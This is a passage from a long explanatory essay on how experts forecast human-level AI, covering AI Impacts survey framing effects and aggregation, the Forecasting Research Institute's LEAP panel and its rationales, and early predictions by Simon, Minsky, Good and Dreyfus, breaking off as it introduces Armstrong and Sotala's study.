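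Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI fourteen years sooner than those surveyed in 2016, but they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about then. These results are compatible, since a task can slip by a year or two without delaying everything else. However, they suggest that researchers don't work out their HLMI date from their dates for the tasks that lead to it.

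Low response rates would bias the results if people who expect AI soon were more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject in the invitation, and they found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of participants said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, so people with a special interest in the question did not dominate the sample. But Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues used to find participants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys of AI researchers may also include too many optimists about AI.

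### How thousands of answers become one year

Each researcher gave three points on their own probability curve, F(t). For example, someone might give HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2075. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. They then averaged the heights of all the curves at each year:

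average F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

The published date is the year this average reaches 0.5. It is often called the median date, but it is not the date the median researcher gave.

The distinction matters most when researchers split into camps. Suppose four researchers in ten think a milestone has no chance of arriving this century. The average can't go above 60% before 2100, and it reaches 50% only when the other six are, on average, 83% sure the milestone has arrived. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found such a split over full automation of labor (FAOL). For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of researchers gave FAOL a probability near zero and another gave it one near 100%. The FAOL date therefore depends heavily on the size of each camp, and may be close to hardly anyone's own forecast. The averaged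 curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski preferred to take the median probability at each year and combine the HLMI and FAOL answers in one curve, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A newspaper could therefore use the same survey to report that experts expect machines to overtake humans in 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski found that the HLMI figure has had far more coverage than the FAOL figure.

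He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, but the alternatives also have problems. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Among researchers who gave the year for a 90% chance of HLMI, the mean answer was about 457,000 years away and the median was 50 years away.

Another option is to take the geometric mean of the odds, by multiplying the odds from all n people together and taking the nth root. This gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average hardly changes, at 5.05%, but the geometric result falls to about 1%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method directly because many of the fitted curves were practically at 0 or 1 in any given year, so one person's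 certainty would have decided the combined result.

He also found that the gamma curves fit some people's answers badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. One researcher had given a milestone a 90% chance of being reached within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%, reducing the chance that it would take longer from 10% to 0.02%. Even so, replacing the gamma curves with ones that pass through every point made little difference to the combined dates.

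The disagreement between researchers is much larger than any of these effects. In Adamczewski's combined figures, a quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Anyone who wants to adjust "the experts' forecast" towards a base rate has to decide which of these forecasts to adjust.

### Every task or every job

HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same milestone. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, since jobs are made of tasks. FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI, but in every survey the researchers predicted that FAOL would arrive more than fifty years later.

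AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. Forecasts for HLMI came from 1,714 researchers and forecasts for FAOL from 774. Random groups of that size should have similar opinions on average, so they should have given similar dates if their answers came from settled beliefs about when machines will be able to do all human work.

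A natural explanation is that most researchers had no date in mind until they saw the question, and constructed one from what the wording suggested. "Every task" might make them think of things AI already does, such as writing code, while "every occupation" might make them think of surgeons and plumbers. This would fit impression matching well, because the date would follow the impression that came to mind. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) suspected that respondents were choosing not to think too hard about the question and assuming that life would go on at a normal pace. Otherwise, he pointed out, they would have to believe that AI could do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations while still being unable to do some jobs.

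Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and they mention some differences between the questions that could make the comparison unfair. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers also answered the FAOL question after giving dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then for a job they thought would be among the last to be automatable.

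The line about disruption probably explains little of the gap. On the averaged curves, the chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, but the chance of FAOL is only 20% by 2051. If the FAOL group agreed with the HLMI group about everything except disruption, it would have to see at least a 60% chance that a disruption prevents the milestone from arriving by 2051, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. Some researchers may be that pessimistic about the next few decades, but it seems unlikely that most are.

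The warm-up better explains the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates. Researchers who have just tried to name the last job a machine could do have a hard case in mind, and FAOL can't arrive until machines can do that job. But HLMI can't arrive until then either, so if researchers would have given later dates for HLMI after the same warm-up, they overlooked the hardest tasks when they gave their actual dates. This explanation doesn't show that the researchers had settled dates and, if anything, shows how they might have constructed them.

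A stronger reply is that researchers reasonably took the two questions to mean different things. A task may sound like a short, well-defined piece of work, whereas a surgeon's occupation also involves deciding what needs doing, handling emergencies and looking after a patient for months. A researcher could believe that AI will do each task well by 2047 but will need much longer to do the whole job, and the definitions don't rule this out. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking the same people both questions and letting them change their answers. If they kept the dates far apart and could explain why, the gap would come mostly from the questions' different meanings.

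### Years or probabilities

The other experiment avoids this difficulty because the milestone stays the same. Half of the researchers gave the probability of reaching the milestone within set numbers of years, and the other half gave the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having reached it.

In 2023, researchers asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also found that asking for probabilities produced later dates in 2022, as it had in 2016. Adamczewski's summary of the raw answers, before any curve-fitting, shows both this effect and the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Each cell in the table gives the median answers of a different group.

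| Milestone | Researchers gave years | Researchers gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Researchers put the chance that machines could do everything people do within twenty years at either 50% or 2%, depending on the wording of the question.

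The same effect appears in forecasts about familiar jobs. The median researcher who gave probabilities thought there was an even chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Among those who gave years, only about 15% chose 2043 or later as the date for an even chance.

Nobody has established why the formats give different answers. People may take the numbers in the question as hints. When asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, they might start with a low one and raise it at each step. When asked for the years that match 10%, 50% and 90%, they have to name a year for 90%, which more or less assumes that the milestone will arrive. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it never will cannot name such a year. But this problem is specific to the 90% question, so it doesn't explain why the 50% dates differ by a factor of two.

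The typical answers are also suspiciously tidy. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, gives the median times for FAOL as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%, each double the one before. Respondents seem more likely to have used a rule of thumb than a calculation, although medians of round numbers tend to be round.

The surveys are better evidence that researchers' expectations have moved than of what year they expect HLMI. The 17-year difference between the formats is larger than the 13-year change in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, but the change is still meaningful because AI Impacts used both formats each time. Among researchers who gave years, the expected wait fell by far more than chance would easily produce (p = 0.0001). Even the probability format's 34-year wait in 2023 was shorter than the combined forecast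 of 37 years in 2022.

Some changes of wording affect researchers' answers more than others. Grace and colleagues found that adding an example to a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research made no difference to the answers, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about priorities than about dates.

The effect of wording also affects how much to correct a forecast. Suppose comparable milestones took 60 years on average and predictability, ρ, is 0.5 (both numbers are invented). Then the 17-year forecast regresses to 38.5 years and the 34-year forecast to 47, which halves the difference between them. If researchers' dates vary this much for reasons unrelated to AI, they probably correlate less with outcomes than they otherwise would, which is a reason to regress them further.

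### Asking how far a field has come

Starting in 2012, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, informally asked a dozen or so AI researchers to look back over the previous twenty years and estimate what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in that time. Most said 5 to 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up.

If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and continues at the same speed, the remaining time is:

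T × (1 − f) ÷ f

With T = 20 and f = 10%, that is 180 years. With f = 5%, it is 380 years. When AI Impacts asked researchers directly in 2016, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. Hanson had asked for a rate of progress and done the division himself, so the people in his sample need not have been more pessimistic than those in AI Impacts' sample.

AI Impacts has included a similar question in its surveys, but the answers implied earlier dates. In 2023 researchers estimated how much of the progress towards human level in their area had happened since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues projected each person's rate forward, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. This was a little sooner than the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI, and far sooner than the 93 years for FAOL. So asking about past progress doesn't reliably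 produce later dates.

The two groups had very different rates of progress in mind. A researcher with ten years in an area who projects another 19 must think the area has covered about a third of the distance so far. Hanson's respondents thought theirs had covered a tenth or less in twenty years. Some of the difference may reflect faster progress, since Hanson began asking in 2012, before most of the recent advances. Hanson also asked everyone about a twenty-year period, while AI Impacts asked about each person's own time in the area, so someone who started in 2018 would be projecting from five unusually good years. Hanson's sample was also very small.

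Projecting a steady rate can greatly overestimate the time remaining when progress is accelerating. Suppose a subfield covered 10% of the distance to human level in the last twenty years, with 3.3% in the first decade and 6.7% in the second. If progress continues to double each decade, the next three decades would cover 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3%, and the subfield would reach human level in just under thirty years instead of 180. In 2023, 60% of researchers said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. The 19-year projection ignores any such acceleration, so it is too long if the acceleration is real and continues.

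But 19 years is the median projection for a single area, and HLMI requires machines to do every task. If one area needs 10 years, another 19 and a third 60, HLMI is 60 years away. Half of the researchers' projections were longer than 19 years, so if their areas differ as much as the projections do, HLMI should take more than 19 years, and quite possibly more than the 24 that researchers gave directly. We can't say how much longer, because some of the spread in projections must come from researchers disagreeing about the same area.

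Asking researchers about past progress makes them consider how fast things have gone, which asking for a date doesn't. But their answers still depend on impressions. Nobody can measure how far translation or robotics is from human level, so a researcher who says 10% has guessed at the remaining distance, and the formula magnifies small differences in that guess. At Hanson's steady pace, changing 5% to 10% takes 200 years off the projection, and a researcher who has just seen an impressive system might easily make that change. Each rate also comes from one area's past, so it is a trend extrapolation rather than a base rate from a set of comparable technologies, and it doesn't account for how accurate earlier projections of this kind were.

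### What a date leaves out

Researchers gave AI Impacts their dates and probabilities, but seldom explained how they reached them. In its timing questions, AI Impacts did not ask which past technologies they had compared AI with, or how accurate they expected such forecasts to be. The wording experiments show that the answers depend on how a question is phrased, but they don't show whether researchers correct for base rates, because phrasing could sway both those who ignore base rates and those who use them carefully.

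The group of researchers who answer also changes from survey to survey. If the same researchers had answered in 2022 and 2023, we could see whether those most impressed by ChatGPT changed their forecasts the most, and whether they later changed them back. The published dates show only how the combined forecast changed.

Before asking about HLMI in its next survey, AI Impacts could show a random half of the researchers how the dates forecast in earlier surveys turned out, since some of the tasks in those surveys have already been achieved. If the two halves gave the same HLMI dates, either the researchers had already taken that record into account or they saw no reason to use it. AI Impacts would need to ask them which. The Forecasting Research Institute collects such reasons from the expert panel it has run since 2025, whose members can explain their forecasts in writing.

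## The reasons forecasters give

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. About once a month, the institute asks the same people five or six questions and requests a written explanation of each forecast. These explanations, which the institute calls rationales, are the most direct evidence we have of how forecasters reach their numbers.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report on the first three waves of questions. Of the 339 experts who answered at least one wave, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 are from the AI industry and 68 are economists. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It pays experts up to $2,000 a year, with extra prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales. People with ties to effective altruism,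 a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk, made up 28% of the experts who responded and 14% of those invited, but giving their answers less weight hardly changed the results.

The participants wrote 1.7 million words over the three waves, though nearly two-thirds came from members of the public. The average expert rationale was 92 words long, which is enough to name two or three considerations but rarely enough to explain how much each one affected the forecast.

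### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered a prize for solving each. By July 2025, mathematicians had solved one. In its second wave, in August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert said 10%, 20% and 60%, but the experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a tenth of them gave at least 95% and another tenth gave 15% or less.

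The most common reason for a high forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Many experts also mentioned AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and its rising scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), most of these forecasters either did not discuss base rates or argued that AI fundamentally changes the situation.

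This looks like impression matching, but forecasters who didn't mention that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems may still have taken it into account, because it was in the question's background notes. The last 25 years, when mathematicians had no capable AI to help them, may also be a poor guide to the next fifteen. But a forecaster who rejects that record still has to decide how much to trust a promise from Hassabis. Some LEAP experts did consider how similar promises had turned out. One called the Anthropic head's forecast that AI would do 90% of coding within six months "a fantastic dud", and another recalled Elon Musk's many claims about self-driving cars.

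Many of the experts with low forecasts did cite the base rate. It is less discouraging than it sounds. If solutions arrive at random, at a rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one more in the fifteen years to 2040 is:

1 − e^(−15/25) ≈ 45%

That includes solutions found without AI, so the figure for AI should be somewhat lower. The lowest quarter of experts gave 30% or less, which could be reasonable given this base rate. However, a rate estimated from a single solved problem is very uncertain.

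Experts with low forecasts also pointed to what current systems could not do. One mathematician wrote that today's AI could apply known techniques but did not seem able to do creative mathematics at all. Several others thought that language models only match patterns, so a solution would require an entirely new kind of system.

These experts may also have based their forecasts on their impressions of current AI. They thought little of its mathematics in 2025 and gave a low probability for 2040. A mathematician can be right about what a system can't do today and still be wrong about what AI will do in fifteen years. To correct for this, they would need to check how well such judgements have predicted what later systems could do, and the institute's summary gives no example of anyone doing so. One expert did have a reason to think the limitation would last. Current training methods need problems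 whose answers a program can score, and such problems may be hard to create once an AI has to do better than human experts.

If the most and least confident forecasters both gave a 45% base rate as much weight as their own impressions, the most confident would lower their forecast from 95% to 70%, and the least confident would raise theirs from 15% to 30%.

Forecasters can also give low probabilities because of the rules. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize, so a solution would have to be published by the end of 2025 to win in 2027. Many experts with low forecasts said this almost ruled out 2027 and 2030, whatever happened in AI, although a solution published in 2028 could still count for 2030. Experts also disagreed about how much help from AI was "substantial", so two people with the same opinion of AI could give quite different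 probabilities.

### Who cites the past

The table condenses the reasons that Murphy and colleagues report for five other questions.

| Question | Reasons for higher forecasts | Reasons for lower forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | Waymo, the leading operator, is more than doubling every year; technologies improve fast once in use | Companies have overpromised before; each city needs its own adjustments |
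| Number of US white-collar jobs | Earlier technologies changed such work and created new roles | AI is good at exactly these tasks; technology firms are already cutting staff |
| Share of new-drug sales from drugs found by AI | These drugs do well in first-phase trials | Approval usually takes over ten years; early successes faded in the second phase |
| AI's share of US electricity use | Companies have announced huge spending on data centres | Permits, power lines and water limit construction |
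| Best score on FrontierMath | Scores have been jumping every couple of months | Rapid progress tends to level off |

Forecasters on both sides appeal to the past when it supports them. Those who expect more white-collar jobs cite history, while those who expect fewer say that AI is different. On new drugs, the forecasters with low estimates cite the record. On driverless cars, one side cites the record of technologies already in use, and the other cites the record of companies' promises. Forecasters may be choosing a number first and then looking for a precedent, but the same pattern would appear if they started with the precedent and derived the number from it.

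One of the arguments about drugs clearly uses regressive reasoning. The forecaster accepted that AI-discovered drugs had done unusually well in early trials, but wrote that they had "quickly reverted to the mean" in later ones. The forecaster therefore expected less success than someone who simply extrapolated from the early results.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many rationales cite a base rate, a trend, the performance of current systems or another person's opinion. The institute's summaries attribute reasons to "most", "many" or "a few" respondents. A count would also depend on the judgement of whoever sorted the rationales. For example, one expert wrote that technologies have historically improved very quickly once people use them in the real world. This could be classed as a base rate, because it refers to past technologies, or as an impression, because it cites no cases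 or figures.

The summaries also compare high forecasters with low ones and have much less about those in between. But a forecaster who had a strong impression and then regressed it towards a base rate might well end up in the middle, so the reasons of people who correct their forecasts may be the hardest to find. Others are in the middle because they can't choose between two views. One expert described feeling torn between thinking people overhype AI and thinking they overrate human intelligence.

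Some forecasters do mention predictability in their rationales. One expert wrote that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to time, "hence broad confidence intervals". Kahneman and Tversky's subjects also lowered their confidence, but they didn't change their predictions. This expert may have moved the central forecast too, but wrote only about the width of the intervals.

Forecasters who agree can give opposite explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the fourth wave, some forecasters thought a bubble explained the high valuations and the rush to build data centres, while others expected AI agents to bring companies much more revenue without more staff.

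### A superforecaster explains his numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the fullest account of one person's method. In it, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, goes through two of his forecasts.

The first question was what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Mayland first checked how often the engineering body that defines levels of automation had changed its definitions, since a new definition could change the answer without any change on the roads. He then checked the arithmetic behind the institute's figure of 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024, and whether the institute had calculated it the same way it would calculate the eventual answer. He noted that the figure covered only Waymo, which publishes good data, but that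 by 2030 the answer might depend on Tesla, Uber and others that could be less open.

The 0.27% that Mayland and his interviewer call a base rate is only the current level of what they are forecasting. A base rate in Kahneman and Tversky's sense would be how quickly comparable technologies had spread. Mayland looked at that next, and decided that driverless cars were probably just entering the steep part of the usual S-shaped curve. He took a growth rate of one doubling a year from Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis. Finally he did a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why. He imagined that an accident might lead to tighter regulation, or that Musk might suddenly turn large numbers of Teslas into driverless taxis.

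His forecasts were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. Three and six doublings of the supplied figure give the same numbers:

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2%

0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3%

Despite his care, the forecast is a plain trend extrapolation. The S-curve and the pre-mortem may be why he kept to the trend instead of adopting one of the faster projections he had read. The supplied figure was worth checking because if the true share in 2024 had been twice as high, both forecasts should have been twice as high.

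On the Millennium Prize problems, Mayland was a high forecaster who did discuss base rates. He found the two-year rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. When the interviewer suggested a rate of one solution in 25 years, he disagreed, because most of the problems are much older than the prize. He reckoned they had been open for about a century on average. Seven problems open for a century each, with one solved, is one solution per 700 problem-years. The remaining six would add up to 90 problem-years by 2040, so the chance of a solution by then would be about 12%, compared with 45% if we count from 2000. But the older record understates the rate of progress, because the Clay Institute could only choose problems that nobody had yet solved.

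Mayland nevertheless gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median superforecaster gave about 20% for 2030. Mayland said that Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most, and that he had to decide how seriously to take a company's chief executive. He also thought there was a good chance of very powerful AI by 2040. A count of rationales that considered a base rate would correctly include his, but the base rate seems to have had little effect on his answer.

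He was also wary of trusting his own sense of how hard the problems are. They seem extremely hard to him, but he pointed out that AI can be good at things people find hard and bad at things people find easy. Most participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments did not allow for this when they predicted which mathematics problems ChatGPT would solve.

### Reasons written afterwards and numbers supplied beforehand

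Mayland gave his explanation after the panel's results were out, and he may have remembered his reasoning as tidier than it was. Written rationales can also mislead, because a forecaster may choose a number by feel and then write an argument for it, and readers couldn't tell from the text. The prizes for good rationales could encourage this. Human judges and language models choose the winners, and the institute keeps the criteria secret to discourage forecasters from tailoring their rationales to them. But forecasters who know they are supposed to start from a base rate might still cite one they didn't use.

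When experts don't mention a consideration, that is also only weak evidence that they didn't think of it, because they might have skipped it as obvious. They also had little time to write, since the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or roughly eight minutes per question, including the writing.

The background figures the institute supplies can also affect the answers. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, and gave the current share as 2%. The median expert forecast 18%, nine times as much. A later version of the study behind the 2% gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%, which makes the forecast a little over a fourfold increase. The mistake didn't matter if experts had a level of about 18% in mind, but if they were thinking of a ninefold increase, they would have said 37% had they seen the newer figure. Murphy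 and colleagues tested whether the default values in the survey's interactive charts affect forecasts, but left the results for a later report. They also warn that giving everyone the same background makes their errors more alike, so averaging many forecasts removes less of the error.

### Votes reported as probabilities

In LEAP's first wave, one question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that this scenario was the best match. The average expert's answer was 23%, but the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, described this as the chance of rapid progress.

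*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compared this to an election. If the polls are good, a candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote could have a 90% chance of winning, not 55%.

The difference can be large, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed with a worked example. In a slightly simplified version, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she still expects 20% to choose "rapid". The institute scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two vote shares, weighted by their probabilities:

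0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

Conversely, if she had answered 23%, as the average expert did, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 5%. Different assumptions about the panel would give a different probability, so we can't recover the experts' beliefs from their answers. We also don't know whether they answered the question as written. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread it, and titotal thinks many others probably did too, since the scenarios ran to several pages.

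The institute's researchers chose the format because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote by the panel gives a definite figure to score forecasts against. They also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the paper's main findings, each of which had several kinds of evidence behind it. By early December 2025 they had corrected the paper and the announcement, which now give the 23% as a predicted share of panellists. titotal suggested also asking experts directly for their own probabilities, even if nobody could score the answers.

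Bouchard also objected that calling one of the scenarios "slow" might lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. Even in that scenario, AI did about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

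### AGI dates and changed forecasts

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

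The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This is again a forecast about the panel, but the 80% is a probability because the experts were estimating how likely a majority was. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

If we treat the medians as one person's answers, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It would reach 50% in around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. News reports can easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which is too early.

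The institute did not ask for an AGI date in the first wave, so there is no earlier date to compare with these. It did repeat a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, measured on the writer Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In the first wave, experts who expected a large effect wrote that AI would replace much human labour and improve itself. Those who expected a smaller one wrote that exponential growth always levels off, that regulation and physical limits would slow AI down, and that it had little to offer the average citizen.

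Nine months later, the average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The institute reported these shifts in its post on the wave but did not give the panellists' reasons for them. Among all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much. We would expect few people to lower their forecasts that far if new systems had simply impressed everyone. Some may have seen reasons for doubt in the same news, and others may just have answered a vague question differently the second time.

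The experts' forecasts in the eighth wave also seem to follow trends less closely than some of their rationales suggest. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At a success rate of 80%, the longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. The superforecasters expected almost the same horizon for the end of 2026, and put eight hours in 2028. Either the experts deliberately allowed for the trend to slow down, which would be a kind of correction, or they answered the two questions separately without comparing them.

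## Seventy years of predictions of human-level AI

Most of LEAP's forecasts are too recent to check, but people have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed.

### Dates from the first programs

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a talk to operations researchers that he had prepared with Allen Newell. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. He also expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no date. The talk appeared in print as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

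Their evidence was largely their own programs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), reports that one had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In 1958 Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would enable computers to prove the theorem and write the music. They cited their experience with logic and chess, although they had not finished debugging their chess program. In October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. No computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997, forty years after the talk.

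In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. People often quote this line, usually from a 1965 reprint, as a failed prediction of human-level AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who read many old forecasts in context for Open Philanthropy in 2016, is less sure that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Machines would be able to do these jobs, but employing people would be more economical. HLMI is a harder milestone because it also requires machines to be cheaper. But Simon was wrong even about the easier milestone, since the machines of 1980 could not do most human work.

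Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He too pointed to existing programs, which played games, learned to play them, solved abstract mathematical problems and dealt with ordinary language. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He probably didn't say this, since he denied it and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

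The mathematician I. J. Good based his predictions less on any one program. In 1962 he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the young Newton's only a little more than that. His dates also kept moving, staying about twenty years away. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, if anyone built one within a century. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and in 1970 he predicted 1994, give or take ten years.

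Simon and Minsky extrapolated from the impressive programs of their day to general ability, as someone would who based a forecast on how impressive the programs seemed. But they also had a theory that justified doing so. Many early researchers thought that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. If that had been true, a decent chess program would have been strong evidence of progress toward general ability. Simon and Minsky also had almost no earlier AI forecasts to learn from, so their mistake may have been relying on a false theory of intelligence rather than neglecting a base rate.

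### Dreyfus and the first step

Dreyfus wrote his 1965 criticism for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that each had early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1960, for example, the creator of a program that proved geometry theorems wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but they were not doing so in 1963.

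Translation was the clearest case. Researchers built a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said a working system had seemed close because researchers had quickly solved many problems, but that these were the simplest ones and the few that remained were very hard.

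Extrapolating from a rate of progress can mislead if researchers solve the easy problems first. Suppose a field solves 80 of its 100 problems in two years. At that rate, it would solve the other 20 in six months. But if the 80 were the easy ones, the rest could take decades. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to Bar-Hillel. He compared it to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky by continuing to climb.

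The argument shows that an early success, by itself, is poor evidence of how much work remains, not that the goal is far away. A forecaster could accept the argument and still predict a slightly earlier date after seeing a good program.

Dreyfus went further and predicted that major progress on some kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example. Taken literally, that looks wrong, because neural networks run on digital computers and, according to Wollowski's course notes *Alchemy and AI* (2024), now outperform people in three of Dreyfus's four areas. Problem solving is the exception, and the Olympiad results of 2025 weaken that exception. However, Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Muehlhauser expected the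 paper to be poor, but after reading it concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about those methods, for roughly the right reasons.

### What the quieter researchers expected

Others in the field were less optimistic than Simon and Minsky. On a panel in 1961, Minsky and his fellow AI pioneer John McCarthy tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timeline, so sceptics may have been common but had less reason to write about timelines.

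Most researchers in a 1972 survey did not make the overly early predictions of human-level AI for which their field became known. The survey, reported by Donald Michie, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Only 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, while 32% expected them in twenty to fifty years and 42% expected them to take longer.

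After about 1973, the researchers who had been optimistic grew more careful. Muehlhauser examined a collection of predictions that includes only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. At a panel in 1984, when investors were excited about AI again, senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest. So AI researchers learned from failed forecasts, although many apparently responded by not publishing dates at all.

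### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

The best-known study of past predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI since 1950, including 95 of when human-level AI would arrive.

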